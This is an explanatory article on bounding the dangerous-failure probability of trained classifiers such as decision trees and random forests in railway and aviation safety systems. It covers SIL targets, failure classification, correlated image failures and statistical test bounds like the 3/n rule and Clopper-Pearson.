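# Quantitative safety models for supervised learning in safety-critical systems, with decision trees and random forests as examples

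## Background: trained classifiers and numerical safety targets

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. In machine learning, an algorithm works out the classifier's rules from examples whose correct class is already known. Such classifiers filter mail and read handwriting, where a mistake does little harm. Engineers would also like to use them where a mistake can injure someone, for instance to tell a stop signal from a go signal beside a railway line. A trained classifier will sometimes be wrong, so anyone who wants to use one for such a task must show that its dangerous mistakes are rare enough. A quantitative safety model is a calculation that puts an upper bound on how often the classifier is dangerously wrong, under stated assumptions.

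The calculation draws on machine learning and safety engineering. Both fields use probability, but as the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out, they often define and interpret the key concepts differently. For example, an aircraft engineer works with a maximum chance of catastrophe per flight hour, while a machine learning researcher usually reports the share of test cases a model gets right.

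### Red points and green points

A problem with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, is enough to show the difficulty. Each input is a number between 0 and 1, so every case is a point in a square with sides of length 1. The inputs might be two colour readings from a camera. A point is labelled red if the right response is to stop and green if it is to go, and the classifier has to predict the label from the two numbers alone.

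Braband, of the train and signalling company Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the certifier TÜV Rheinland, posed nearly this task as a research challenge in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They imagined an engineer who receives a set of two-dimensional points in two classes and knows only that the decision is safety-related. They asked under which assumptions the engineer could argue that a classifier is safe, and how anyone could check those assumptions in practice. If nobody can answer this for points in a plane, they reasoned, at least some kinds of AI algorithm should not be used in safety functions. A student competition later used tasks of this kind.

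The classifier can make two kinds of error. Labelling a red point green is a dangerous failure, because the train goes when it should stop and people may die. Labelling a green point red is an availability error, where the train stops unnecessarily and the passengers lose a few minutes. Safety engineers knew this distinction long before machine learning. In *Reliability of Safety Systems*, Rausand gives a protection system two main functions: to act when a dangerous condition arises, and not to act when there is none.

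Accuracy, the share of correct answers, counts both kinds of error equally, although only labeling a red point green is dangerous. On a set of 300 red and 700 green points, one classifier might label 1 red point green and 19 green points red, while another labels 19 red points green and 1 green point red. Both are 98 percent accurate, but the second makes 19 times as many dangerous errors. Counting only dangerous errors is also inadequate, because a classifier that always answers "red" makes none but would never let a train move.

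### Learning from labelled examples

Supervised learning means fitting a rule to examples labelled with the right answer. Braband and Schäbe compare it to drawing the best straight line through a set of measurements, as every engineer did at school. A fitted model can score well even when it has the wrong shape. In 1973 the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed four small data sets that share the same fitted line and the same summary statistics to at least two decimal places, but look very different when plotted. In one, the points follow a curve, and in another, a single outlier tilts the line.

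Developers usually divide their labelled examples into three parts. With 10,000 examples, they might use 6,000 as training data, from which the algorithm derives the rule, and another 2,000 as validation data, which they use to choose between versions of the classifier. If they try twenty versions and keep the one with the fewest validation errors, that version probably did better than the others partly by luck, so its validation error rate is probably lower than its error rate on new examples would be. They therefore hold back the last 2,000 examples as test data until every choice is final. The error rate on the test data is a fair estimate of the error rate on new examples, provided that the test examples resemble the new ones.

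Statisticians make that proviso precise by assuming that the points are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). "Identically distributed" means that every point comes from the same probability distribution. For a safety claim, this has to be the operational profile, the distribution of the inputs that the classifier will receive in use. "Independent" means that one point carries no information about which point comes next. Video easily breaks independence. A camera on an approaching train may record a hundred frames of one signal, and these are close to being one observation.

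Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, doubt that collections of images can meet the standard in most domains. In their view, the usual way of gathering pictures, class by class from search engines or by hand, is not random sampling. They allow some exceptions. For example, all the X-ray images that one hospital takes in a year can count as a random sample, but only of that hospital's images, and only if X-rays change little from year to year. The two-input problem avoids some of this trouble because its inventor can generate the points and knows where they come from, whereas an engineer with real sensor data has to argue that the data are a random sample.

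### How a decision tree grows

A decision tree is a set of nested if-then rules. Each internal node compares one input with one threshold, and each end node, or leaf, holds a label. To classify a point, the program starts at the top and follows the comparisons down to a leaf.

The usual algorithm for growing a decision tree is CART (classification and regression trees). As the online chapter *Decision Trees* describes, CART splits the training set in two using a single input and a single threshold, then splits the subsets in turn. It chooses each split by scoring how mixed the resulting groups are, often with the Gini impurity. For a group with a share p of red points, the Gini impurity is 2p(1 − p), which is 0 if all the points have one colour and reaches its maximum of 0.5 at an even mix.

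Suppose that there are 100 training points, 58 red and 42 green, with an impurity of 2 × 0.58 × 0.42, or about 0.49. The test "x₁ ≤ 0.4" separates 40 points, all of them red, from 60 points of which 18 are red. The impurities are 0 and 0.42, and their average, weighted by group size, is about 0.25. The test "x₂ ≤ 0.7" would put 30 red points on one side and a mixture of 28 red and 42 green on the other, for an average of about 0.34. CART takes the lower figure and splits on x₁. The left-hand group needs no more work. In the right-hand group the test "x₂ ≤ 0.7" now separates the colours completely, and the tree is finished with three leaves:

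- if x₁ ≤ 0.4, the label is red;
- if x₁ > 0.4 and x₂ > 0.7, the label is red;
- if x₁ > 0.4 and x₂ ≤ 0.7, the label is green.

On the square, each leaf is a rectangle. The first rule covers a strip along the left edge, the second covers a block at the top right, and the third covers the remaining block at the bottom right, which is 42 percent of the area. With more inputs, the leaves are higher-dimensional boxes that never overlap and together fill the whole input space, as Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019) describe in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*. Such a tree can follow a slanted border between red and green only in steps.

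This tree can fail dangerously only in the green rectangle. An engineer who distrusts the rectangle's left edge can move the threshold from 0.40 to 0.45, which changes the tree's output from green to red on 3.5 percent of the square. Points in that strip that are truly red no longer cause dangerous failures, but those that are truly green now cause needless stops.

Trees also have a well-known weakness called overfitting, in which the learned rule reproduces accidents of the training data that do not recur in use. For example, if somebody mislabels an extra training point deep in the red strip as green, and CART keeps splitting until every leaf is pure, the tree will have a small green box around that point. The tree then fits its training data perfectly, but every red point that later lands in the box is a dangerous failure. Developers limit overfitting by capping the depth of the tree or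 requiring a minimum number of training points in each leaf.

### From one tree to a forest

A random forest addresses the same weakness by averaging over many trees. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) defines it as a collection of trees, each grown with independent randomness and each casting one vote for a class. The randomness enters at two points.

Before growing each tree, the algorithm draws a bootstrap sample by picking N points at random, with replacement, from the N training points, so some points can appear several times and others not at all. The chance that a given point never appears is (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, or about 37 percent for large N, so each tree grows without roughly a third of the data. At each node, the algorithm then searches for the best split among only a few randomly chosen inputs. In the two-input problem, this means choosing either x₁ or x₂ at random. Breiman grew the trees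 to full size without pruning, and typically used a hundred trees per forest.

Each tree is trained on its own sample, so the mislabelled point from the example above is missing from about a third of the samples, and the trees trained on it have different boxes around it. In most places the majority vote overrides the error. Breiman measured error rates of 31.7 percent for individual trees and 15.9 percent for the forest on a set of sonar signals, and 20.6 and 6.3 percent on handwritten postcode digits.

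*Classic machine learning methods*, a 2023 textbook chapter, distinguishes two ways for a forest to vote. In hard voting, the most common label wins. In soft voting, the forest averages the probabilities that the trees assign to each class and picks the class with the highest average. The two rules can give different answers. Suppose a point is either red or green, and three trees give it probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9 of being red. Two of the three trees label the point green, so the hard vote is green, but the average probability of red is 0.57, so the soft vote is red. A safety calculation for a forest therefore has to use the same voting rule as the software.

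Trees and forests make good examples for safety models and are also widely used in industry, where much of the data comes as tables of sensor readings. In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026) at the train manufacturer Alstom write that tabular and time-series data are highly important in railways, although research on explaining models concentrates on images. They recommend decision trees, among other simple models, because engineers and auditors can follow the whole decision. A tree divides the inputs into a finite number of boxes, so a program can check every box and establish what the tree does for every possible input. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani extended this to forests of moderate size, but the number of path combinations grows too quickly for the method to handle forests with many trees or many input variables. No comparable exact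 analysis exists for neural networks with billions of parameters.

### Functional safety and its four levels

Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. It covers an automatic train stop, with its sensors, computer and brakes, but not other safety measures such as guard rails. The general standard for functional safety is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, and many industries have derived their own standards from it.

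The work begins with a hazard analysis. In the procedure set out by HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, engineers identify what can go wrong, estimate how often it would happen and how bad it would be, and compare the result with the risk they can tolerate. If the risk is too high, protection must reduce it to the tolerable level. Suppose that without protection a train would run past a stop signal once in ten years, each time causing a collision, and that the railway can tolerate one such collision in 20,000 years. The protection may then fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed.

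A safety integrity level (SIL) expresses such a requirement as a grade from 1 to 4. The standard has two scales, depending on how often the system has to act. If it has to act no more than once a year, the measure is the average probability of dangerous failure per demand, meaning each time it has to act. If it acts more often or all the time, the measure is the frequency of dangerous failures per hour. Rausand gives the bands as follows.

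| SIL | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

One failure in 2,000 demands is 5 × 10⁻⁴, so the train protection in the example needs SIL 3. On the hourly scale, the highest dangerous failure rate within SIL 4 is one failure in about 11,400 years of continuous running.

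The required safety integrity level (SIL) depends on what a failure would do, regardless of the technology used, so Braband and Schäbe treat the control system as a black box when determining the level. They write that a nursing robot that carries patients surely needs a SIL, while an assistance system normally needs none if a human can always override it. Face recognition may need one, depending on what its result triggers.

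Trained models fall far short of these targets. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues report that the usual aim is 80 to 99 percent accuracy, and that railways currently use AI only for functions that are not safety-critical. The comparison with hourly targets is rough because accuracy includes both kinds of error and is measured per decision. Still, a classifier that decides once a second with 99 percent accuracy makes 36 errors an hour. If only one error in a thousand were dangerous, it would have 0.036 dangerous failures an hour, about 3,600 times the upper limit for SIL 1.

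The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Voting on the third edition of its first part closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and the 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*What is IEC 61508?*). The new edition will clarify how the standard applies to AI software.

### Does a wrong label count as a random failure?

IEC 61508 classifies failures by cause as well as by effect. Ladkin (2018) quotes the 2010 edition's definitions in *Systematic and random error in systems*. A random hardware failure results from physical degradation and occurs at an unpredictable time. A systematic failure follows deterministically from some cause, such as a mistake in the specification or the code, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or the procedures can remove it. All failures other than random hardware failures are systematic, including all software errors.

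The distinction determines which failures can be handled numerically. Hardware of a given type wears out at a rate that engineers can measure, and they can lower the risk with spare units and regular tests. A spare copy of a faulty program offers no such protection, because both copies fail together. The standard therefore prescribes careful development methods against systematic faults, and the draft of the third edition, the IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), repeats that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified".

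By these definitions, a trained classifier's mistakes are systematic. If the three-leaf tree labels a red point at (0.5, 0.6) green, every copy of the tree will make the same mistake every time, so a spare unit running the same tree will not help. Braband and Schäbe still propose treating such mistakes as random. They argue that the classifier's decisions carry statistical error because its rule was learned from a random sample of training points, and that the standard's demand for predictable behaviour can be met in a statistical sense. Under their proposal, the classifier should use up a share of the SIL's failure budget, meaning the dangerous random failures that the SIL permits.

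Their proposal stretches the standard's wording, since nothing in the classifier degrades, but its core idea is sound. The tree's output at (0.5, 0.6) is fixed, but whether the next input falls there is random, and one can try to bound the probability that it does. That probability depends on the operational profile as much as on the tree, so the same software fails more often when installed on a line where such points are common.

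## What the failure probability of a trained model means, and how its target is set

### Where the chance comes in

After training, developers freeze the classifier, so it always gives the same answer to the same input. The chance of a wrong answer therefore comes only from uncertainty about which input arrives next.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, writes the probability of failure as a sum over all possible inputs x:

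probability of failure = Σ Pr(x) × 1(x)

Here Pr(x) is the probability that x is the next input in operation, and the indicator 1(x) equals 1 if the classifier gets x wrong and 0 otherwise. For inputs that vary continuously, such as x₁ and x₂, an integral replaces the sum. Pai counts every wrong answer, but in the red and green problem the indicator should equal 1 only where the tree labels a red point green.

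Suppose that points are truly green only where x₁ > 0.45 and x₂ ≤ 0.7. The tree puts its threshold for x₁ at 0.40, so it labels every red point in a strip 0.05 wide and 0.7 high as green. If the points encountered in operation are spread evenly over the square, 3.5 percent of them fall in the strip and the failure probability is 0.035. On another railway line, camera readings might fall in the strip only once in 10,000 cases, and the same tree would have a failure probability of 0.0001.

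Machine learning researchers already study this quantity under the name generalisation error, which is a model's average loss on new cases. The loss is the penalty the researcher assigns to each answer. The simplest choice, zero-one loss, is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Pai proves that the generalisation error of a two-class model under zero-one loss equals its failure probability. Averaging the loss means multiplying each input's loss by that input's probability and adding up the results, which gives the sum above. The equality still holds if the loss is 1 for dangerous failures only, so results about generalisation error can also support a safety argument.

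The formula assumes that each input has one correct label. If the same two readings sometimes come from a red signal and sometimes from a green one, and the tree labels them green, the indicator has to be replaced by the fraction of cases with those readings in which the signal is red. Engineers can only estimate or bound the sum, because nobody knows the operational profile exactly.

### The objection that a known error will recur

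Braband and Schäbe proposed treating a classifier's mistakes as random failures. In *Anwendung Künstlicher Intelligenz in der Bahntechnik für sicherheitsrelevante Anwendungen* (2022), an article on AI in railway technology, they also state the main objection to doing so, which is that a classifier that gets a case wrong during validation will get the same case wrong in service, and probably similar cases too. This raises the question of whether a railway may put a safety system into service when it knows that the system answers certain inputs wrongly.

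They consider two strict policies. The railway could exclude the failing inputs and their surroundings from use, or it could require error-free validation. The second policy becomes hard to uphold if an error turns up later, in trial running or in service. They conclude that one probably has to tolerate some errors, and therefore a certain hazard rate, which should be derived from the failure rate allowed for the function.

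This is more a practical concession than a justification. They say they give the classifier a share of the failure rate because AI "is not deterministic" and decides with certain probabilities. That is wrong for the frozen classifiers they discuss. Chance affected their training, but training ends before the classifiers go into railway service.

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) give a better reply in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*. They accept that software fails systematically, whether or not it contains a trained model. But the numerical target in a safety standard applies to a whole safety function, and systematic faults add to that function's actual failure rate just as worn hardware does. Developers should prevent, remove and guard against such faults. Some will remain, but a remaining fault does harm only when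 an input activates it, and one can try to forecast how often that happens. Kläs and colleagues think this is especially reasonable for trained components, where faults very likely remain and good methods exist for estimating how often they are activated.

They also pair the numerical target with a separate requirement to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which greatly weakens the objection. A developer who discovers the error in the strip between 0.40 and 0.45 may not leave it there just because the model still meets the target. If the threshold can be moved with little effort, the developer has to move it. The target allows for errors that nobody has found or that are not reasonably practicable to remove.

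Pai defends the same step in aviation, where the software guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities and practitioners usually leave software errors out of the calculation. Pai includes the trained component's errors, arguing that if the inputs follow a probability distribution, so do the outputs. Wrong answers then have a long-run frequency, even though the component's answer to each input is fixed in advance.

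There is less agreement on whether existing standards allow this. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues argue that current software standards do not fit trained models, because they deal only with systematic errors, and call for new ones. Braband and Schäbe suspect that solving the problem under the present standards would be quicker. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023), a study of driverless freight trains, notes that under UL 4600, an existing standard for autonomous products, a failure model may include the residual faults of imperfect machine learning.

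One part of the objection still stands after these replies. Imagine a network with 5,000 signals, one of which the classifier always misreads when it is red. If trains meet all the signals equally often, the classifier misreads one red signal in 5,000, a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴. Hardware with the same failure probability would fail at different places, but the classifier fails at the same signal every time, so on a train that passes it daily, the classifier will misread it the first time it is red. The average is correct for the network but badly understates the risk to passengers on that route, so an assessor should ask where the errors occur as well as how often.

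### Working down from the harm to the component

The hazard analysis sets how often an accident is tolerable. Engineers then divide that allowance among the parts of the system that could cause the accident. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues cite the Copenhagen Metro, where the interlocking, which prevents conflicting train movements, must meet SIL 4 and door management must meet SIL 3.

In civil aviation, the permitted failure rate depends on which of four grades of severity a failure falls into. Under the guidance that Pai uses, a failure with minor effects, such as slightly more work for the crew, may occur up to once in 1,000 flight hours. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) reproduces a scheme with limits of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour for major failures, 10⁻⁷ for hazardous ones and 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic ones.

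The grade depends on what the rest of the system does with the classifier's answer, so the same network could get different grades in different systems. Schumann's *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications* describes a classifier that reads the signs beside runways and taxiways. If it only announces signs to a pilot who is fully in charge, it falls under level D, for minor failures. If it can also trigger an emergency stop, it falls under level C, for major failures. In an aircraft without a pilot, it falls under level A or B, for catastrophic or hazardous failures.

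Engineers divide the allowance using a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the component failures that could cause it. In an illustrative table by Durand and colleagues, a landing system may lose its heading information at most once in 10⁹ approaches, but its trained runway detector may miss the runway once in 10,000. The detector's target is looser partly because conventional subsystems monitor its output and keep it within bounds. The division must also account for the number of functions, because railway hazard rates apply per function and per hour, as *Scaling a Blockchain-based Railway Control System Prototype for Mainline Railways* (2021) explains. A system with 100 functions, each at the SIL 4 limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour, could therefore produce a dangerous failure every million hours, or about every 114 years.

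Car makers have a different starting point because they can compare a system with human drivers. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety work behind BMW's first approved system that drives by itself under limited conditions. The criterion was a positive risk balance, meaning that the system should prevent more harm than it causes. Fraunhofer's conference preview *Safetronic 2024* outlines a method for turning German accident statistics into an hourly limit. The method deducts a typical 10⁻⁸ per hour for hardware failures, then considers a common motorway scenario with an interim target of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

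### An aircraft braking system worked through

*Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) examines a system that uses a neural network to detect "No Entry" signs in camera images while an aircraft taxis, and alerts the crew if it finds one. Pai corrects parts of this safety assessment and derives from it how often the network can be allowed to miss a sign in a single image. The derivation uses only the network's error probability, so it would work the same way for a random forest.

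The pilot is supposed to see the signs anyway, so a missing alert counts as minor and the objective is 10⁻³ per flight hour, or 4 × 10⁻³ over the assumed four-hour flight. The fault tree allocates a tenth of this, 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, to cases in which the network's misses keep the system from tracking a sign. Pai then halves the allocation to 2 × 10⁻⁴, citing the flight time and an average of two signs per flight. He labels the result "per flight", but the next step concerns a single sign, and the arithmetic works only if the result is per sign.

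The system can detect a sign from at most 85 metres away, and the aircraft may be taxiing at 30 knots, about 15 metres a second. The aircraft covers 46 metres during the three seconds the pilot takes to react, and it needs another 20 metres to stop. That leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection, during which the network processes 12 images.

A single detection is not enough for an alert. The system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of the 12 images, so it loses the sign if the network misses it in 7 or more. Pai treats each image as an independent trial with the same miss probability p. The chance of exactly k misses then follows the binomial distribution:

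Pr(k misses) = C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. Pai finds that the allowance is just used up at p = 0.124. The figure holds up when recomputed: seven misses have a probability of 1.84 × 10⁻⁴, eight add 0.16 × 10⁻⁴ and nine or more add 0.01 × 10⁻⁴, for a total of 2.0 × 10⁻⁴. The threshold is consistent too, since with 12 images every result has either at least six hits or at least seven misses.

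A network that misses a sign in one image out of eight would thus be good enough. To leave some margin, Pai requires a miss probability of at most 0.1, which lowers the chance of losing a sign to 5 × 10⁻⁵. He also defines a "tolerable miss ratio" of 0.187, which is the average share of misses among 12 images plus one standard deviation. This ratio is easy to confuse with the limit of 0.124. The ratio is a poor limit for any single sign, because a network that misses exactly 10 percent of images would exceed it at about one sign in nine.

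The acceptable miss rate depends heavily on the threshold. The network could miss 17 percent of images if five detections were enough, but only 8.3 percent if the system needed seven. (Pai's limits, read off a graph, are slightly higher, at 17.7 and 8.7 percent.) Dmitriev and colleagues had chosen a threshold of five and allowed a miss probability of 0.19 per image. By the binomial formula, the chance of losing a sign is then 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice what is allowed. Lowering the threshold also makes it easier for false detections to raise an alert, and Pai leaves false detections to future work.

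### When images of one sign fail together

The mild limit of 0.124 per image depends on the network's failures being independent from image to image. Consecutive images are about a tenth of a second apart and show the same sign, in the same light, from positions about a metre and a half apart. If glare or dirt hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next. The table compares four patterns of failure, in all of which the network misses 12.4 percent of images overall.

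| How the misses occur | Chance of losing a sign | Multiple of the allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Each image independently | 0.0002 | 1 |
| Three successive images at a time | 0.007 | 35 |
| In every image of 1 sign in 100, otherwise independently | 0.010 | 50 |
| All twelve images together | 0.124 | 620 |

The third row is perhaps the most realistic. The network detects 99 signs out of 100 well, missing them in 11.5 percent of images, and never detects the hundredth. Even if it never missed any of the others, it could meet the target only if at most one sign in 5,000 always went undetected.

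Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent. He argues that the binomial model serves only to write the requirements, and that engineers must check the finished system against them with realistic, correlated image sequences. He adds that the requirements meet the safety objective by construction. This is true of the whole-sign requirement, which restates the allowance of 2 × 10⁻⁴, but not of the single-image requirement. A network that misses every image of 1 sign in 100, and 9 percent of the images of the other signs, satisfies the single-image limit of 0.1 but misses whole signs at 50 times the allowed rate. The safety claim must therefore rest on the whole-sign requirement, and a test of that requirement must count each sign once, however many images there are of it.

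### From a probability per decision to a rate per hour

Standards give continuously operating functions a target per hour, while a classifier's errors come per decision. The conversion is a multiplication:

dangerous failures per hour = decisions per hour × failure probability per decision

Suppose that a train passes 20 signals an hour, one in ten of them red, and that the classifier labels one in 10,000 red signals as green. The probability that the next signal is red and misclassified is 0.1 × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁵. At 20 signals an hour, this gives 2 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour, or one every 5,000 hours. Multiplying the two red signals an hour by the miss probability of 10⁻⁴ gives the same rate. Multiplying all 20 signals by 10⁻⁴ would give a rate ten times too high, because that probability applies only to red signals.

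A miss probability of 10⁻⁴ is the upper limit of SIL 4 on the per-demand scale, but the hourly failure rate in this example is 20 times the upper limit of SIL 1. The two scales are consistent because the per-demand scale applies only to systems that have to act at most once a year. One demand a year (8,760 hours) with a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, which is about the SIL 4 limit on the hourly scale. The train in the example meets two red signals every hour, so its classifier could miss at most one red signal in 200 million to stay within SIL 4.

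The engineer also has to decide what counts as one decision. If the camera takes 50 images of each signal, and the classifier processes 100 images of red signals an hour, a miss probability of 10⁻⁴ per image produces 0.01 wrong images an hour. Suppose a single wrong image is enough to let the train proceed. If the wrong images occur singly, the train wrongly proceeds 0.01 times an hour. If they occur in runs of 50, so that the classifier misreads either every image of a signal or none, the train wrongly proceeds only 0.0002 times an hour. Clustering reduces the number of dangerous events here because a run of wrong images causes only one event. It had the opposite effect in the braking system, which can tolerate scattered misses but not a run of them.

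Overall accuracy cannot replace the failure probability in this calculation, because it also counts needless stops as errors and changes with the mix of signals. If only one signal in 10,000 on a line is red, a program that always outputs "green" is 99.99 percent accurate but misses every red signal. Braband and Schäbe therefore insist on weighting errors by their importance instead of counting them.

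A target failure probability can cover a narrow set of failures. In an example from Kläs and colleagues, a stop-sign detector must have a probability below 0.002 of missing a stop sign without warning that its answer may be wrong. This probability concerns only images that contain a stop sign, so the test excludes images without one. A miss with a warning does not count, because the car can then slow down or ask the driver to take over.

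## What test results alone can show

The most direct way to check a failure probability against its target is to run the frozen classifier on new cases and count its dangerous errors. This doesn't require looking inside the classifier, so the arithmetic is the same for a three-leaf tree as for a large neural network. Braband and Schäbe (2022) outline this black-box procedure for railways, in which the developer uses a very large sample of cases whose right answers are known. The cases can come from a simulation or from working trains, where the classifier runs without controlling anything.

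Test results support a bound only if the test cases are drawn independently from the operational profile, are correctly labelled, and were not used to build the classifier.

### The 3/n rule

Let p be the failure probability. The classifier gets through n independent tests without a dangerous error with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p makes a clean result unlikely, so a clean result is evidence against a large p. By convention, the developer rules out every p that would produce a clean result less than 5 percent of the time. The bound is then the solution of

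(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a dangerous error, the developer can claim with 95 percent confidence that p is below 0.001. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

If the tree whose threshold sits at 0.40 instead of 0.45 is used on a line where camera readings fall in the faulty strip once in 10,000 cases, p is 0.0001. A test of 3,000 points has a 74 percent chance of missing the strip, and the developer would then correctly claim a bound of 0.001. A test of 30,000 points has only a 5 percent chance of missing the strip, but the developer would then claim a bound slightly below 0.0001, which is false.

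A confidence level of 95 percent means that the procedure yields a false bound at most 5 percent of the time. It does not mean that a classifier that passes the test is 95 percent likely to meet its target, although Ladkin (2015) explains it roughly that way in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*. For example, if a company only ever tested classifiers that miss their target, every one that passed would still miss it.

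When the target applies only to red signals, only red test cases count towards n. If one signal in ten is red, collecting 3,000 red ones takes about 30,000 signals.

### When the classifier makes errors in the test

If the classifier makes k dangerous errors in n tests, the same reasoning applies to the binomial distribution. The bound is the value of p at which k or fewer errors would have a probability of just 5 percent. This is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. For one error, the equation is

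(1 − p)ⁿ + n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

and the solution is p ≈ 4.74/n. The bound involves no approximation: as *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (2021) sets out, it holds with at least the stated confidence for any test size and any true p. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, argued that researchers should change their habits and report classification results with a bound of this kind.

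The table gives the number of tests needed at 95 percent confidence. The last column uses Hoeffding's inequality, a more general bound.

| Target for p | No errors | One error | Two errors | Hoeffding, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,740 | 6,300 | 1.5 million |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 47,400 | 63,000 | 150 million |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 474,000 | 630,000 | 15 billion |

The shortest test, which allows no errors, is not always the best choice. To have a 90 percent chance of passing it, a classifier has to be about 28 times better than its target. To have the same chance of passing a longer test that allows one error, the classifier has to be only about nine times better.

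The developer has to choose the test plan in advance. Suppose the plan is 3,000 tests with no errors allowed, but one error occurs and the developer extends the test to 4,740. A classifier with p of 0.001 can then pass with either no errors in the first 3,000 tests or one error in those and none in the next 1,740, which raises its chance of passing from 5 to 7.6 percent.

### Why Hoeffding's inequality needs so many more tests

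Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average of any n independent quantities that lie between 0 and 1. The chance that the true average exceeds the observed one by more than t is at most exp(−2nt²). *COIN* (2025), a paper on filtering the answers of language models, derives this bound alongside the Clopper-Pearson one. Setting the expression to 0.05 gives t = √(1.5/n). With no errors observed and a target error rate of 0.001, this requires 1.5 million tests, 500 times as many as the exact calculation.

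The difference comes from how much the test result can vary by chance. Hsu (2023) notes in *Some uses of the binomial distribution* that the standard deviation of a measured error rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). It is largest when p is one half, at 0.5/√n. Hoeffding's inequality does not use p, so it has to allow for this maximum even when errors are rare. When p is about 1/n, the standard deviation is also only about 1/n. The exact bound accounts for this, so ten times as many error-free tests lower it by a factor of ten, whereas Hoeffding's bound falls by a factor of only about three.

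*Understanding Understanding* (2024) reports the same gap for a test of whether a language model gives ridiculous answers less than 0.052 percent of the time. Hoeffding's inequality would have required about ten million samples, while a sharper method needed fewer than 10,000. According to *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025), Hoeffding's original 1963 paper also contains a version that takes the variance into account, and its bound shrinks as 1/n when there are no errors.

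The exact bound no longer tightens at the fast rate once errors are common. If a classifier errs in 1 percent of cases, going from 10,000 to a million tests narrows the gap between the observed error rate and the bound from 0.18 to 0.017 percentage points. A hundred times as many tests therefore make the gap about ten times smaller, as with Hoeffding's bound.

### Using the same test data more than once

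The 3/n rule assumes the developer tests one classifier once. Suppose a developer tests 20 trees on the same 3,000 points and keeps one that made no dangerous errors. If every tree has a p just above 0.001, each has about a 5 percent chance of making no dangerous errors in the test. If the trees err on different inputs, the chance that at least one makes none is about 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent, so the result no longer supports 95 percent confidence that the chosen tree's p is at most 0.001.

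The developer can correct for this by dividing the permitted 5 percent equally among the 20 trees. If each tree has at most a 0.25 percent chance of passing wrongly, the chance that any of them does is at most 5 percent, however much their errors overlap (the union bound). Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.0025 gives p ≈ 6/n, so the developer needs 6,000 clean tests instead of 3,000. Even for 1,000 trees, 9,900 would be enough, because the number of tests needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of trees.

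The correction works only if the developer had all the trees ready before seeing any test results. Suppose the test reveals one dangerous error, at x₁ = 0.42, and the developer moves the tree's threshold from 0.40 to 0.42 to remove it. The tree now makes no dangerous errors on the test data, which have become training data, but it is still wrong between 0.42 and 0.45. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) makes the same point about models that depend on earlier test results, and gives the amount of data needed for the obvious solution, a fresh test set for every round. With the union bound still applied, 20 rounds at a target of 0.001 would take 20 × 6,000, or 120,000 error-free tests.

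*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) presents an algorithm that lets developers check many models against one test set, even when they choose each model based on earlier results, and proves that they will not overfit to it. In theory, reusing a test set of n points for k models can distort the results by as much as √(k/n). *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) explains that the distortion is smaller in practice because successive models make largely the same errors. That is reassuring for public benchmarks, but a safety claim needs a guarantee. The simplest way to get one is to make every choice on validation data and run the final test once.

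If a classifier fails that final test and its developer repairs it, the developer can follow a rule that Littlewood and Wright proposed in 1997, which is to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the count and assume that the repair changed nothing. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) recalls this rule, which is stricter than restarting the count from zero, as the developer will be tempted to do.

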